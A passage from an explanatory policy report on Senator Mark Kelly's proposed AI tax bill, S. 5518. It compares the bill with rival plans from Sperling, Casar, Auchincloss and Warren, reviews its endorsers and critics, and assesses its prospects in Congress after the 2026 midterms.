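Sperling, who endorsed Kelly's bill, opposes this approach. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) agrees that the public should share in very large AI gains, but he argues that equal payments to everyone undervalue work and would probably crowd out spending on new jobs. He cites Franklin Roosevelt, who created jobs for the unemployed even though his aides told him in 1933 that sending them checks could cost much less.

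A rough calculation supports Sperling's point about crowding out. An annual $1,000 payment to every American would cost $340 billion. At the $40,000 a year assumed earlier for a service job, the same money would pay for 8.5 million jobs, more than the roughly 7 million Americans who are unemployed when the unemployment rate is 4 percent. The government could not create that many useful jobs quickly, but even a tenth of the money would pay for a very large program.

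His point about work is less convincing for payments of this size. Jones and Marinescu (2022) found that Alaska's dividend did not reduce employment overall, although it increased part-time work. A payment large enough to live on might have a different effect.

Equal payments would also reach gig workers, people caring for relatives and graduates who have never had a job, an advantage that Sperling's argument leaves out. These people might get nothing from Kelly's higher unemployment benefits. But for someone who has lost a $62,000 salary, $1,000 is a poor substitute for those benefits.

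### Casar's tax on tokens

Casar's plan is closer to Kelly's. He introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (H.R. 10044) on August 6, 2026, with fellow Democrats Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. It would tax "token usage" and create a Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. The agency's name recalls the Works Progress Administration, a New Deal jobs agency.

The starting tax rate is unconfirmed, as is whether the new agency would hire people itself or pay others to do so. According to the official record, the existing laws that the bill cites include those on the minimum wage, union organizing, family leave and federal employees' health insurance, so Casar probably wants the jobs to come with decent conditions.

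The plan's best feature is the link Osmonbekov reported between its tax rate and unemployment, because the tax would raise more money when more people needed jobs. Kelly's advertising tax would probably raise less.

Kelly's byte count is more consistent than a token count for text, but it would tax images much more heavily. OpenAI has counted a detailed generated image as about 4,000 tokens, roughly the same as 16 kilobytes of text. The image file might be 1 megabyte, about 60 times the size of that text. A token tax would therefore treat images and text more evenly.

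Mallory McMorrow, a Democratic state senator in Michigan, has also called for a token tax, which would apply only to commercial uses and pay for apprenticeships, Roll Call reported. Exempting consumers is popular, but Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumers' use of AI before businesses' use.

### Taxing ads, electricity and fortunes

Auchincloss's 50 percent tax has a much higher rate than any existing American tax on digital ads. It would raise about $121 billion a year if the largest platforms had $250 billion in taxable American ad revenue (the middle estimate used earlier), three companies each got the $2.5 billion exemption, and no one changed their behavior in response to the tax.

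Auchincloss's 50 percent tax on ad revenue would certainly change how platforms make money. If a platform spends 60 cents to earn each additional dollar from ads, a 50-cent tax would make it lose 10 cents on that dollar, so it would sell fewer ads or charge users a subscription. The title of his bill, the Education Not Endless Scrolling Act, suggests that he would welcome less advertising even if the tax then raised less money. Kelly needs steady revenue for his fund, so he has good reason to choose a much lower rate.

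Auchincloss's plan is weak as a response to AI because it would miss companies that earn little from ads. Anthropic, which sells access to its models, would owe nothing, however many jobs those models replaced. Kelly's bill depends less on advertising because it includes two other taxes.

Warren set out her ideas in a May 2026 column in Time. Roll Call reported that she proposed an excise tax on the energy that data centers use, along with a wealth tax and a corporate minimum tax. She wrote that the money could help pay for health care, education and a good job for every American. The rates for these taxes are unconfirmed.

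A tax on data center electricity would be easy to collect, because utilities already meter it. It would encourage companies to save power, as the charge in Kelly's 2025 roadmap would have done. But it would probably not raise much on its own. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers used 176 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, so a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would have raised less than $1.8 billion. Data centers use more electricity now. The tax would also fall on the electricity they use for email, banking and streaming video, which would be hard to separate from the electricity they use for AI.

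The wealth tax would apply to fortunes that no tax in Kelly's bill would reach, such as a founder's shares in a company that has never made a profit. A bill that Warren introduced in 2021 would have taxed household wealth between $50 million and $1 billion at 2 percent a year, and wealth above $1 billion at 3 percent. At those rates, a founder with $10 billion of stock would owe $289 million a year without selling any of it.

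The usual objections to a wealth tax are fairly strong here. Shares in a private AI company are hard to value and can lose value quickly, so a founder might pay tax on a fortune that later disappeared. The Constitution also requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes among the states by population, and opponents would argue that a wealth tax is one. Sanders's tax avoids the valuation problem when it is collected in stock, because taking half of the shares doesn't require knowing what they are worth.

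General tax reforms have the advantage of being useful whether or not AI destroys many jobs. Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation told Roll Call that lawmakers should stick to reforms that are sound regardless of how AI develops, though he probably did not mean a wealth tax.

### The Sperling plan for displaced workers

Kelly discussed his bill on December 2, 2026, at Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy. The event page, *Policies to Put Workers First in the AI Era* (Economic Dignity Lab and Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2026), lists the bill as S. 5518. The schedule included a conversation with Kelly and then a panel on other plans, including the new one from Sperling and Leibenluft. Sperling founded and directs the Economic Dignity Lab, according to *McCourt School Welcomes Gene Sperling and the Economic Dignity Lab* (McCourt School of Public Policy).

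Kelly told the audience that for people who lose a job and can't feed their children, "almost nothing else matters", according to Targeted News Service. The panel was to include Ioana Marinescu, one of the economists who studied Alaska's dividend, and a tax adviser from the Senate Finance Committee, which would probably handle Kelly's bill.

El-Balad's *Mark Kelly* (2026) lists five parts of the Sperling plan:

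- up to two years of support for people in training
- 25,000 job counselors
- wage insurance for displaced workers over 35 who earn up to $150,000
- programs that respond quickly when an industry starts cutting jobs
- incentives for employers to retrain their staff

These details may be unreliable, because El-Balad's short report gets Leibenluft's first name wrong. The full plan is probably *Five policy planks*, the paper in which Equitable Growth argued against waiting for certainty about job losses.

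Much of the plan would fill gaps in Kelly's bill. Two years of support would let people take the longer courses that 26 weeks of unemployment benefits would not cover. Counselors are also a good choice, since they raised earnings in Mathematica's trial while extra training money did not. About 1.6 million people receive unemployment benefits in a typical week, so 25,000 counselors would have about 64 people each. If each counselor cost $100,000 a year, including office costs, the total would be $2.5 billion a year.

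Wage insurance would make it easier for the worker in the earlier example to give up her $900 benefit for an $800 job. If it covered half of the drop from her old $1,200 wage, as an older version for people who lost jobs to trade did, she would receive a total of $1,000 a week in the new job. The share that Sperling and Leibenluft would cover is unconfirmed.

The evidence for wage insurance is encouraging. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) studied the older program, which was open only to workers aged 50 and over, and found that people just old enough to qualify returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years than people slightly too young. The program appears to have paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on other benefits. But a permanent program for workers over 35 would be much larger, and some employers might offer lower wages if they knew the government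 would make up part of the difference.

According to the Economic Security Project's *Shaping Markets*, Leibenluft has concluded from the failures of past aid to workers displaced by trade that help should match the scale of the disruption, arrive quickly and leave workers some choice. Programs that expand automatically when an industry cuts jobs would meet the first two aims. Published accounts of Kelly's bill don't mention any automatic expansion of this kind.

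The main objection to plans like this one is that nobody knows which workers AI will displace. *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, an article in The Argument, gives the example of radiologists. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested about a decade ago that hospitals stop training them, yet radiology jobs are more popular than ever. Subsidies for radiologists would have been a waste, so the article recommends improving the response to economic shocks of every kind.

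This is a good argument against choosing occupations in advance, but most of the Sperling plan doesn't choose them. Counselors and wage insurance can help someone whose factory moved abroad as well as someone whose employer bought an AI system. The age limit is harder to defend. A displaced 30-year-old can lose as much pay as a 40-year-old, and the best evidence of AI's effects so far concerns people under 26. Many people that young have no earlier wage to insure, so Kelly's paid service jobs would help them more than anything in Sperling's plan.

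## Who has endorsed the bill, and who has criticised it?

Unions, former Democratic officials and Arizona leaders have endorsed the bill, but fewer than half of its known endorsers clearly said that companies should pay for it. There is little published criticism, and most of it concerns how the bill measures AI use. No AI company, advertising group or Republican politician appears to have responded to the bill itself, although some have taken positions on similar taxes.

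Senator Mark Kelly released at least 18 endorsements on the day he introduced the bill. The names at the end of his list are unconfirmed. Of the first 17 endorsers, seven are from Arizona and six held posts in Democratic administrations. A senator's office chooses whom to ask and which statements to print, so the list is poor evidence of how widely people support the bill.

### Unions

National union leaders Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters and Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers endorsed the bill. So did two Arizona locals, Teamsters Local 104 and Local 99 of the United Food and Commercial Workers, which represents grocery workers.

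O'Brien praised the bill for protecting workers and supporting them "as their job evolves". Many Teamsters drive trucks, and self-driving vehicles threaten their jobs more directly than chatbots do. The union has lobbied for laws that would require a human operator in heavy autonomous trucks, including two California bills that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2023 and 2024. Nothing reported in Kelly's bill would keep human drivers in trucks, but it would help those who lost their jobs. O'Brien may also be the endorser with the most influence among Republicans, since he spoke at their 2024 national convention.

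Weingarten said the bill would ensure a "Big Tech tax" went directly to workers and communities. In 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed $23 million to an academy, run with her union, that trains teachers to use AI. Unlike a tax, such funding lets companies choose which projects to support and stop when they like. Weingarten also called innovation and safety "two sides of the same coin" and argued for regulation, but the bill has no reported safety rules.

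Both leaders liked workers having a place "at the table", probably meaning on the AI Horizon Fund's council. If the council could only give advice, unions would have less influence than these statements imply.

Jim McLaughlin, the president of UFCW Local 99, said the bill "holds big tech companies accountable" for AI's effects on workers. Supermarkets would probably owe none of the taxes, but a cashier who lost a job to self-checkout could presumably use the fund's programs. This makes the bill attractive to unions whose members work outside the technology industry.

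Karla Schumann of Teamsters Local 104 expected the bill to help unions "thrive for generations to come". Unions run many apprenticeship programs, so they could receive some of the fund's grants. Their support, even if sincere, is therefore weak evidence that the training would work.

### Former officials

Gina Raimondo, who was President Biden's commerce secretary and now heads the organization RAISE US, said that the country can't leave workers behind "if we want to win the global AI competition". This argument about competitiveness could persuade people who don't care whether technology companies pay their fair share. But Raimondo did not mention the taxes, and Senator Rounds has argued that taxing AI would drive it to other countries.

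Erika McEntarfer ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics until President Trump fired her in August 2025, after a weak jobs report. She is better qualified than most of the other endorsers to judge what AI has done to employment, and her statement is cautious. She refers to AI's "potential disruption" and welcomes policies for people starting their careers and those who lose jobs mid-career. She did not say that AI had already caused large job losses, and economists have measured only small ones.

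Bharat Ramamurti, a former deputy director of Biden's National Economic Council, said the bill "offers many good ideas" but didn't say which ones. Mieke Eoyang, who worked on cyber policy at the Defense Department, praised Kelly for thinking carefully about lost jobs and rising costs.

Gene Sperling gave the most detailed endorsement. He mentioned new careers, new businesses, service jobs and unemployment benefits, and described the companies that would pay as "those profiting from AI-induced displacement of workers". That description doesn't fit the taxes well, because a company would owe the advertising tax whether or not its AI had displaced any workers.

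Sperling's enthusiasm for the service jobs fits his other work. In November, he wrote that Silicon Valley leaders had promoted universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a way to live with permanently higher joblessness instead of preventing it. He is also more involved with the bill than most endorsers. His Economic Dignity Lab co-hosted Kelly's December event at Georgetown, where the program included Sperling's plan for displaced workers, according to the lab and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth.

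### Technology figures

Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, made the clearest case for the taxes, saying that the companies bringing in AI "should pay to fix the societal harms it will cause". Microsoft could easily owe some of the money, but Shirley does not speak for the company. He stopped being president in 1990 and left the board in 2008, so his support does not show a split within the industry.

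Jason Goldman, the former White House official who said that the industry would pay for the bill, earlier helped build Blogger and Twitter. He recalled watching "policy arrive years after the consequences did" and wanted protections for workers in place before AI disrupted their jobs. That is a fair argument for preparing unemployment offices early, but it is less useful for deciding what to tax, because the companies that profit most from AI in five years may not be the ones profiting now.

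### Civil rights and Arizona leaders

Al Sharpton's National Action Network, a civil rights organization, sent a separate letter of support. In his own statement, Sharpton said that companies profiting from AI owe something to the workers it displaces, and he praised the bill's "real money" for training, paid work and a stronger safety net.

The Arizona leaders' statements varied more. Regina Romero, the mayor of Tucson, wanted workers to have support "paid for by the AI corporations". Kate Gallego, the mayor of Phoenix, thanked Kelly for trying to invest "some of the profits" from AI in workers. Her wording fits the excess profits tax best, since a company could owe the other two taxes without making a profit. Kris Mayes, the state's attorney general, said Arizonans needed to prepare for AI and were lucky to have Kelly, but she did not mention the bill.

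Governor Stephen Roe Lewis of the Gila River Indian Community supported the bill and said it was critical for Congress to include tribal governments as it develops AI policy. It is unconfirmed whether the fund's council would have a tribal member or whether tribal governments could apply for grants directly.

Michael Crow, the president of Arizona State University, called the bill a "critical step forward" and said that the university was committed to helping with its education and training. He did not say in his statement who should pay. Arizona State is one of the country's largest universities and could be a major recipient of training grants. It also has close ties to the AI industry, and in January 2024 it became the first university to partner with OpenAI.

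### Support for the taxes is narrower than support for the bill

The table sorts the 17 endorsers by what they said about companies' responsibilities. A few placements are debatable, especially McLaughlin's, since holding companies "accountable" could mean taxing them.

| Main point of the statement | Endorsers |
| --- | --- |
| Companies should pay | Gallego, Goldman, Romero, Sharpton, Shirley, Sperling, Weingarten |
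| Companies should be accountable or share AI's gains, with no mention of payment | Eoyang, Lewis, McLaughlin, Ramamurti |
| Workers need help, with no mention of who pays | Crow, McEntarfer, O'Brien, Schumann |
| Kelly is showing leadership | Mayes, Raimondo |

Of the 17 endorsers, only Weingarten used the word "tax", and none mentioned digital advertising, data generation or excess profits. Sperling came closest to discussing the design of the taxes when he praised the detail of the bill's revenue proposals, but did not say which details he liked. The endorsements therefore show some support for making the industry pay, but almost none for the particular taxes Kelly chose.

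Training was the most popular use of the money among endorsers. Seven mentioned training or skills, while only Sharpton and Sperling clearly referred to unemployment benefits or a stronger safety net for people who lose their jobs. Training is easier to praise, partly because hardly anyone opposes it. But higher unemployment benefits could cost more than the rest of the bill, and the evidence for them is better than the evidence for general retraining.

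### How the list differs from the roadmap's supporters

Nearly two dozen public figures backed Kelly's AI for America roadmap in September 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *U.S. Sen. Mark Kelly presents 'AI for America' roadmap*, which named six. Three of them, Shirley, Crow and McLaughlin, later endorsed the bill. It is unconfirmed whether the other three did: Julie Su, who led the Labor Department under Biden; Suresh Garimella, the president of the University of Arizona; and Claudia Ruiz of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organization.

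Su's absence from the first 17 names is a little surprising. She had supported the roadmap because it would make "those who profit from AI take responsibility" for sharing the gains with workers, which is close to Kelly's argument for the taxes. She may appear later in the list, or Kelly may not have asked her to endorse the bill.

The earlier supporters were also backing a broader plan. Two days after releasing the roadmap, Kelly said on a panel at Arizona State that data centers would put "a real strain on utility companies", according to ASU News' *Sen. Kelly, ASU President Crow discuss AI industry workforce training* (2025). The fund he described there would have paid for energy and water projects as well as training. Shirley also mentioned data centers' demand for electricity when he endorsed the roadmap, but his endorsement of the narrower bill is only about harms to society and support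 for workers.

It is unclear whether the AFL-CIO has endorsed the bill. Its president, Liz Shuler, commended Kelly and Representative Fitzpatrick for their letter on AI at work, according to Kelly's office. She also said the federation looked forward to working with members of both parties who put "working families over tech billionaires". But Kelly and Fitzpatrick asked in the letter for human oversight and worker involvement, not new taxes, so her praise for it does not show whether she supports the bill.

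McLaughlin's support does not settle the question either. The Washington Examiner called him president of the Arizona AFL-CIO in 2025, but Kelly lists him only as president of his UFCW local. Even a state federation would not speak for the national one. The teachers' union and the UFCW belong to the AFL-CIO, but the Teamsters left it in 2005.

### Critics of the bill and of similar taxes

Leahey is the only critic known to have publicly examined the bill's provisions. His objection to the 10-kilobyte unit concerns the design of the AI-usage tax, and someone who strongly favored taxing AI companies could agree with him. Kelly could address much of the objection by changing the unit.

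No tax policy institute appears to have published an assessment of the bill. Experts at the Tax Foundation and the Tax Policy Center have questioned taxes aimed at AI in general, and their arguments would apply to parts of Kelly's plan. But their view of the bill could depend on how its taxes are designed. Gordon and Patel, for example, were less critical of a tax on windfall profits than of one on tokens.

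Free-market groups have written more about other proposals than about Kelly's bill. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026) attacks Sanders's bill for giving the federal government significant control over AI companies. Kelly's bill would not give the government any shares or votes, so that objection does not apply to it. The Reason Foundation criticized Kelly's roadmap, but before he had specified the three taxes.

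### What companies, advertisers and Republicans have said

Roll Call quoted no company or trade group in its story on the bill, and none appears to have issued a statement since. Companies may have contacted Kelly privately, or may see little reason to spend time on a bill without co-sponsors.

Some AI executives have been open to taxes on their own industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios in May 2025 that the government might take perhaps 3 percent of the revenue whenever a company makes money from someone using a model. He called this a "token tax", although it would be based on price. Kelly's tax would be charged by the amount of data instead. At the example prices used earlier, a rate of 0.075 cents per 10 kilobytes would equal 3 percent of the price of text but about 47 percent of the price of video. Amodei's suggestion therefore does not show whether he would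 support Kelly's tax.

The technology industry has fought hardest against taxes on digital advertising. The US Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups, including NetChoice, sued to stop Maryland's digital advertising tax. As far as is known, they have not publicly raised the same objections to Kelly's bill.

Republicans have also said little about the bill itself. Rounds's warning was about AI taxes in general. Kelly quoted President Trump in his floor speech, but those remarks, which O'Sullivan also reported, were about fears of AI and new guardrails. Trump made them before Kelly introduced the bill.

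The Trump administration shares some of Kelly's stated aims. The Washington Examiner reported that Trump had promised "a worker-first AI agenda" in July 2025, alongside a rapid expansion of data centers. His AI Action Plan called for AI literacy courses and for using existing federal money to retrain people displaced by AI. It did not propose a new tax on technology companies to fund this. A Republican could therefore support much of Kelly's training agenda but reject his way of financing it, though no prominent Republican appears to have taken that position on this bill.

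Critics on the left seem to have been just as quiet. Sanders, Casar and Warren have their own plans, and Sanders's would take far more from AI companies than Kelly's would, but none of the three is known to have criticized Kelly's bill.

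## Can the bill pass Congress?

The whole bill has almost no chance of becoming law before 2029. It will lapse on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers but will not have enough votes to override a veto by President Trump. A few of its training ideas could pass sooner if Kelly separated them from the taxes.

### A month left in this Congress

The bill, S. 5518, had made no known progress by early December 2026. Roll Call found no co-sponsors on September 25, and it is unconfirmed whether any senator has joined since. There is also no known hearing or matching House bill. The Senate sent Sanders's AI tax bill to the Finance Committee, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker page *Impose an excise tax on systemically important AI activity*, so Kelly's bill is probably there too.

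Republicans control both chambers until January 3 and have no reason to use their last weeks in charge on a Democrat's tax bill. Kelly will lose little when the bill lapses, because neither chamber is known to have worked on it.

Whether Kelly has said he will reintroduce the bill is unconfirmed. He probably will, since he was still promoting it at Georgetown on December 2, and his office sent a press release about the talk two days later, according to Targeted News Service.

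### What the midterms changed

Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 House seats in November, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). They will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two independents who caucus with them, Stevenson reports in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*. Chuck Schumer of New York will lead the Senate majority. He kept his post on December 1 by defeating Chris Van Hollen of Maryland in a secret ballot, according to Brown's *Schumer Fends Off Van Hollen to Reclaim Senate Majority Post* (2026).

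The new majorities will choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get hearings and votes. Ron Wyden, the top Democrat on the Finance Committee, is in line to replace its Republican chair, Mike Crapo. Kelly is not on the committee, so he would depend heavily on Wyden. Wyden has his own bill to raise unemployment benefits, and he could combine its more detailed benefit rules with Kelly's taxes. That would probably improve the policy but leave Kelly with less of the credit.

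The bill would have an easier time in committee than in the full Senate. Senators can filibuster most bills, prolonging debate to prevent a vote, and it normally takes 60 votes to stop them. Democrats would need four Republicans even if all 56 members of their caucus agreed. Sarah Binder, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, told Stevenson that a bill written to win four Republicans might have to move so far from the Democratic position that it attracted a dozen. For Kelly's bill, that would probably mean dropping the taxes.

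Democrats could abolish the filibuster by majority vote, but Binder doubts they will. Trump could still veto their bills, and a future Republican majority could then pass its own much more easily.

The Constitution requires tax bills to start in the House. That rule will matter less in 2027, because a Democratic House could pass a version of Kelly's taxes first. The Senate could also add the taxes to a House revenue bill. In 2009, it passed the Affordable Care Act by replacing the text of a House bill about tax credits for military homebuyers. If the Senate sends over its own tax bill instead, the House normally returns it.

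### Trump and Johnson

Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. Using an NBC News estimate of 259 Democratic House seats, Stevenson calculates that Democrats would need votes from 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. No Republican is known to support Kelly's taxes.

Trump does not appear to have taken a position on the bill. On AI, he has mainly pressed Congress for a single national standard that overrides state laws. In December 2025 he ordered his aides to draft one and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He has also fought foreign taxes that resemble Kelly's advertising tax. In June 2025 he broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies' digital revenue, and Canada dropped the tax within days.

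But Trump has supported giving the government a share of some technology companies' stock or revenue. In 2025 his administration acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, and he said that Nvidia could sell some advanced chips to China if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. He could present those deals with individual companies as his own achievements, which would be harder to do with a tax written by a possible Democratic candidate for president.

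Trump and Kelly are also on bad terms. In November 2025 Trump accused Kelly and five other Democrats in Congress of sedition after they made a video reminding troops that they could refuse illegal orders. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally censured Kelly in January 2026.

House Speaker Mike Johnson can keep the bill off the floor for only one more month. Hakeem Jeffries of New York, the House Democratic leader, will probably replace him in January. In 2025 Johnson supported a 10-year ban on state regulation of AI, arguing that 50 different sets of rules could harm national security. Kelly has criticized Johnson's doubts about federal guardrails, but Johnson's position on AI taxes is unconfirmed.

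### Which parts could pass with 51 votes?

Budget reconciliation is the usual way around the filibuster for taxes and spending. It would work roughly like this:

1. The House and Senate agree on a budget resolution, which tells certain committees to change taxes or spending by set amounts. The president does not sign it.
2. Those committees write the changes, and the House passes them as one bill.
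3. The Senate debates the bill for no more than 20 hours, so nobody can filibuster it.
4. Senators can challenge any provision under the Byrd rule, which limits what the bill may contain. It takes 60 votes to keep a provision that breaks the rule.
5. The Senate passes what is left by simple majority, both chambers agree on the same text, and the president signs or vetoes it.

The Byrd rule excludes provisions that do not change federal spending or revenue, and those whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions the rule excludes. The table gives a rough forecast for Kelly's bill, whose full details are unconfirmed.

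| Part of the bill | Could it qualify? | Possible problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The three taxes | Almost certainly | Side rules that raise no money |
| $30 billion in starting money | Probably | Repayment only moves money between government accounts |
| Training and service jobs | Yes, if the bill itself provides the money | Permission to spend money later does not change spending |
| Higher unemployment benefits | Probably, if the fund pays | New rules for state programs |
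| Council to oversee the fund | Doubtful | Little effect on the budget |

The unemployment benefits have a good precedent in March 2021, when Democrats used reconciliation to extend a federal supplement of $300 a week. But a few weeks earlier, the parliamentarian had advised that a $15 minimum wage did not qualify for reconciliation, although the Congressional Budget Office expected it to change the deficit by billions of dollars. A rule requiring states to pay benefits of 75 percent of earlier wages from their own taxes would resemble the minimum wage proposal more than a federal payment would.

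Congress has already tried to put AI policy through reconciliation. House Republicans included the 10-year ban on state AI regulation in their 2025 tax bill. Senate Republicans rewrote it as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, and the parliamentarian allowed that version. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Democrats could similarly attach conditions to Kelly's grants, such as a ban on replacing existing employees with participants in service jobs.

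The Byrd rule also forbids adding to the deficit after the period the budget covers, which is usually ten years. This could be the hardest requirement for the unemployment benefits to meet. The earlier estimate for a version without caps was an extra $35 billion a year. Covering that would take an advertising tax of more than 18 percent, or a lot of money from the other two taxes. Congress could avoid the problem by making the higher benefits expire, but then workers would have no guarantee of them in the long run.

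Trump could still veto the bill. Binder told Stevenson that reconciliation under Trump would be "a messaging tool, not a legislative tool". Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, similarly expects Democrats to pass some popular proposals that they know Trump will veto, to show voters what they would do after the 2028 election. Kelly's bill could be one of them. A vetoed bill would not help workers at first, but to pass it Democrats would have to settle the details, and they would get an official estimate of how much the taxes would raise.

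### Would Democrats agree on it?

With 56 seats, Democrats could lose five of their senators and still win a simple-majority vote. In 2021 they had only 50, so Joe Manchin of West Virginia could stop President Biden's Build Back Better plan by himself. Casey Burgat, who studies Congress at George Washington University, told Stevenson that influence would move "from individual holdouts to groups of them".

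Such groups could plausibly form against Kelly's bill. The Democratic Party's new members include at least five candidates backed by the Democratic Socialists of America and moderates such as James Talarico of Texas and Roy Cooper of North Carolina, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). Members on the left may prefer Sanders's public ownership plan or want a higher tax. Senators from states that usually vote Republican may worry about small businesses that advertise online, and those from California and Washington state represent the companies that would pay the tax.

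Congress may also take up other issues before AI taxes. Reed and Freeman (2026) reported in *Democratic leaders outline agenda after sweeping Congress in midterms* that Democratic leaders planned to start with high costs, corruption and Trump's nominees. Kelly could present his bill as help with costs for people who lose their jobs. But opponents would answer that companies would raise prices to cover an advertising tax, and some companies probably would.

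### Kelly's possible run for president

Kelly has not said whether he will run for president in 2028, but he has been preparing as if he might. He had hinted at a bid by August (Murray, 2026, *In Tucson, Sen. Mark Kelly hints at 2028 bid*). By mid-October he had backed 74 candidates, campaigned in 16 states and spent $14.1 million helping Democrats, according to a Politico report quoted in *Mark Kelly Stays on the Campaign Trail* (Political Wire, 2026). His last stops before the midterms were to include Nevada, New Mexico and New Hampshire, which vote early in the Democratic primaries.

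In November Kelly rehired Emma Brown, a longtime aide who had been running the gun-safety group he founded with his wife, former representative Gabrielle Giffords. Political Wire's *Mark Kelly Brings Back Top Political Aide* (2026) quotes Politico's report that the couple would "finalize a decision about 2028". Arizona's other senator, Ruben Gallego, is also considering a run, and the two could compete for the same donors and endorsements, according to the Arizona Republic story in Political Wire's *Kelly and Gallego Headed for Campaign Collision* (2026).

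A presidential campaign by Kelly would make the bill better known but could make it harder to pass before the election. Other senators with presidential hopes would have little reason to co-sponsor a rival's signature plan, and Republicans would have even less reason to give him a victory. The 74 candidates Kelly helped may be more willing to support the bill, though some of them may have been running for state offices and have no vote in Congress.

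The bill's best chance would come in 2029, if Democrats won the presidency and kept both chambers. They could then use reconciliation without fear of a veto. Kelly would not have to be president, since another candidate could adopt his taxes, just as his own roadmap borrowed other people's ideas. But his Senate term ends in January 2029, and if he left the Senate without winning the White House, someone else would have to take up the bill.

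### Polls and industry money

Polls suggest that taxing AI is popular. Project 270 found that 64 percent of voters in battleground states were in favor. Working Families Power, an organization allied with the left-wing Working Families Party, found support among 69 percent of working-class voters. The sample sizes, dates, exact questions and Working Families Power's definition of "working-class" are unconfirmed. Each figure covers only some voters, so neither is an estimate for the whole country.

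Support for the bill in polls could depend heavily on how the question is worded. "Should big AI companies pay to retrain workers they replace?" would get more support than "Should Congress tax AI use, even if some prices rise?" Kelly's bill would do something close to both, so a poll with only the first question would exaggerate support for it.

Respondents may also be expressing their views on big business in general. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 63 percent of Americans wanted higher taxes on large businesses and corporations, almost the same share as in the Project 270 poll. A few months later Congress cut business taxes. Public support could help Kelly in a Democratic primary, but it has not been enough to get higher corporate taxes past Republicans.

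Support can also fall once opponents start advertising. In 2018, a proposed carbon fee in Washington state led in a poll a month before the vote. Oil companies funded most of a roughly $31 million campaign against it, and about 57 percent of voters rejected it.

The AI industry could afford a campaign like that. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped start a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Meta started its own political groups. On the other side of the debate over regulation, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The groups' final totals for the 2026 elections are unconfirmed, and none is known to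 have campaigned against Kelly's bill.

These groups formed mainly to fight over regulation, and the companies behind them might disagree about taxes. OpenAI could owe little excess profits tax for years, for example, while Meta would start paying the advertising tax at once. But the cryptocurrency industry has shown how this kind of spending can influence senators. In 2024 its super PACs spent about $40 million to help defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who led the Senate Banking Committee. The next year, 18 Democrats voted for a bill the industry wanted on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar. Some of them had other reasons to support it, but all of them would have known about the spending against Brown and his defeat.

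### What might pass without the taxes?

Kelly's AI DATA Act, by comparison, has two Republican sponsors and would cost companies almost nothing. Similar bills on AI and work also avoid new taxes. One of them, S. 4476, would create a voluntary system for companies to report on their workforce and a Labor Department group to improve data on how AI affects early-career workers, according to a table of AI bills from the American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute. The bill would provide no new money directly.

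Training is the part of the tax bill most likely to pass on its own. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the AI Workforce Training Act in the House to help employers teach staff to use AI. Companies could deduct 30 percent of approved training costs, up to $2,500 per worker each year, according to *New Bill Targets AI in the American Workplace*, an article on the conservative site Liberty Nation. If that is an ordinary deduction, it would save a company at most $525 per worker at the 21 percent corporate tax rate, while a tax credit would save up to the full $2,500.

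That bill can attract Republicans because it would lower companies' taxes, while Kelly's would raise them. It would also help a different group of people, since employers could claim the tax break only for existing staff and graduates who cannot find a first job would get nothing.

A small trial of the paid service jobs might also be possible. At the $40,000 per job assumed earlier, $200 million would pay for 5,000 one-year jobs, enough to test whether they lead to permanent work. Republicans might accept the trial more readily if employers paid part of the wages. The higher unemployment benefits are much less likely to pass alone, because they could cost tens of billions of dollars a year and many Republicans believe generous benefits discourage work. In 2021, nearly all the states that ended pandemic benefits early had Republican governors.

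Even a modest bill with support from both parties may not advance. Gallego and Dan Meuser, a Pennsylvania Republican, sponsored the SCAM Act, which would require online platforms to take reasonable steps against fraudulent ads. It would affect some of the same companies as Kelly's advertising tax but would not tax them. The *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a guide to pending bills from the law firm Steptoe, still listed the act as "Introduced" in August 2026.
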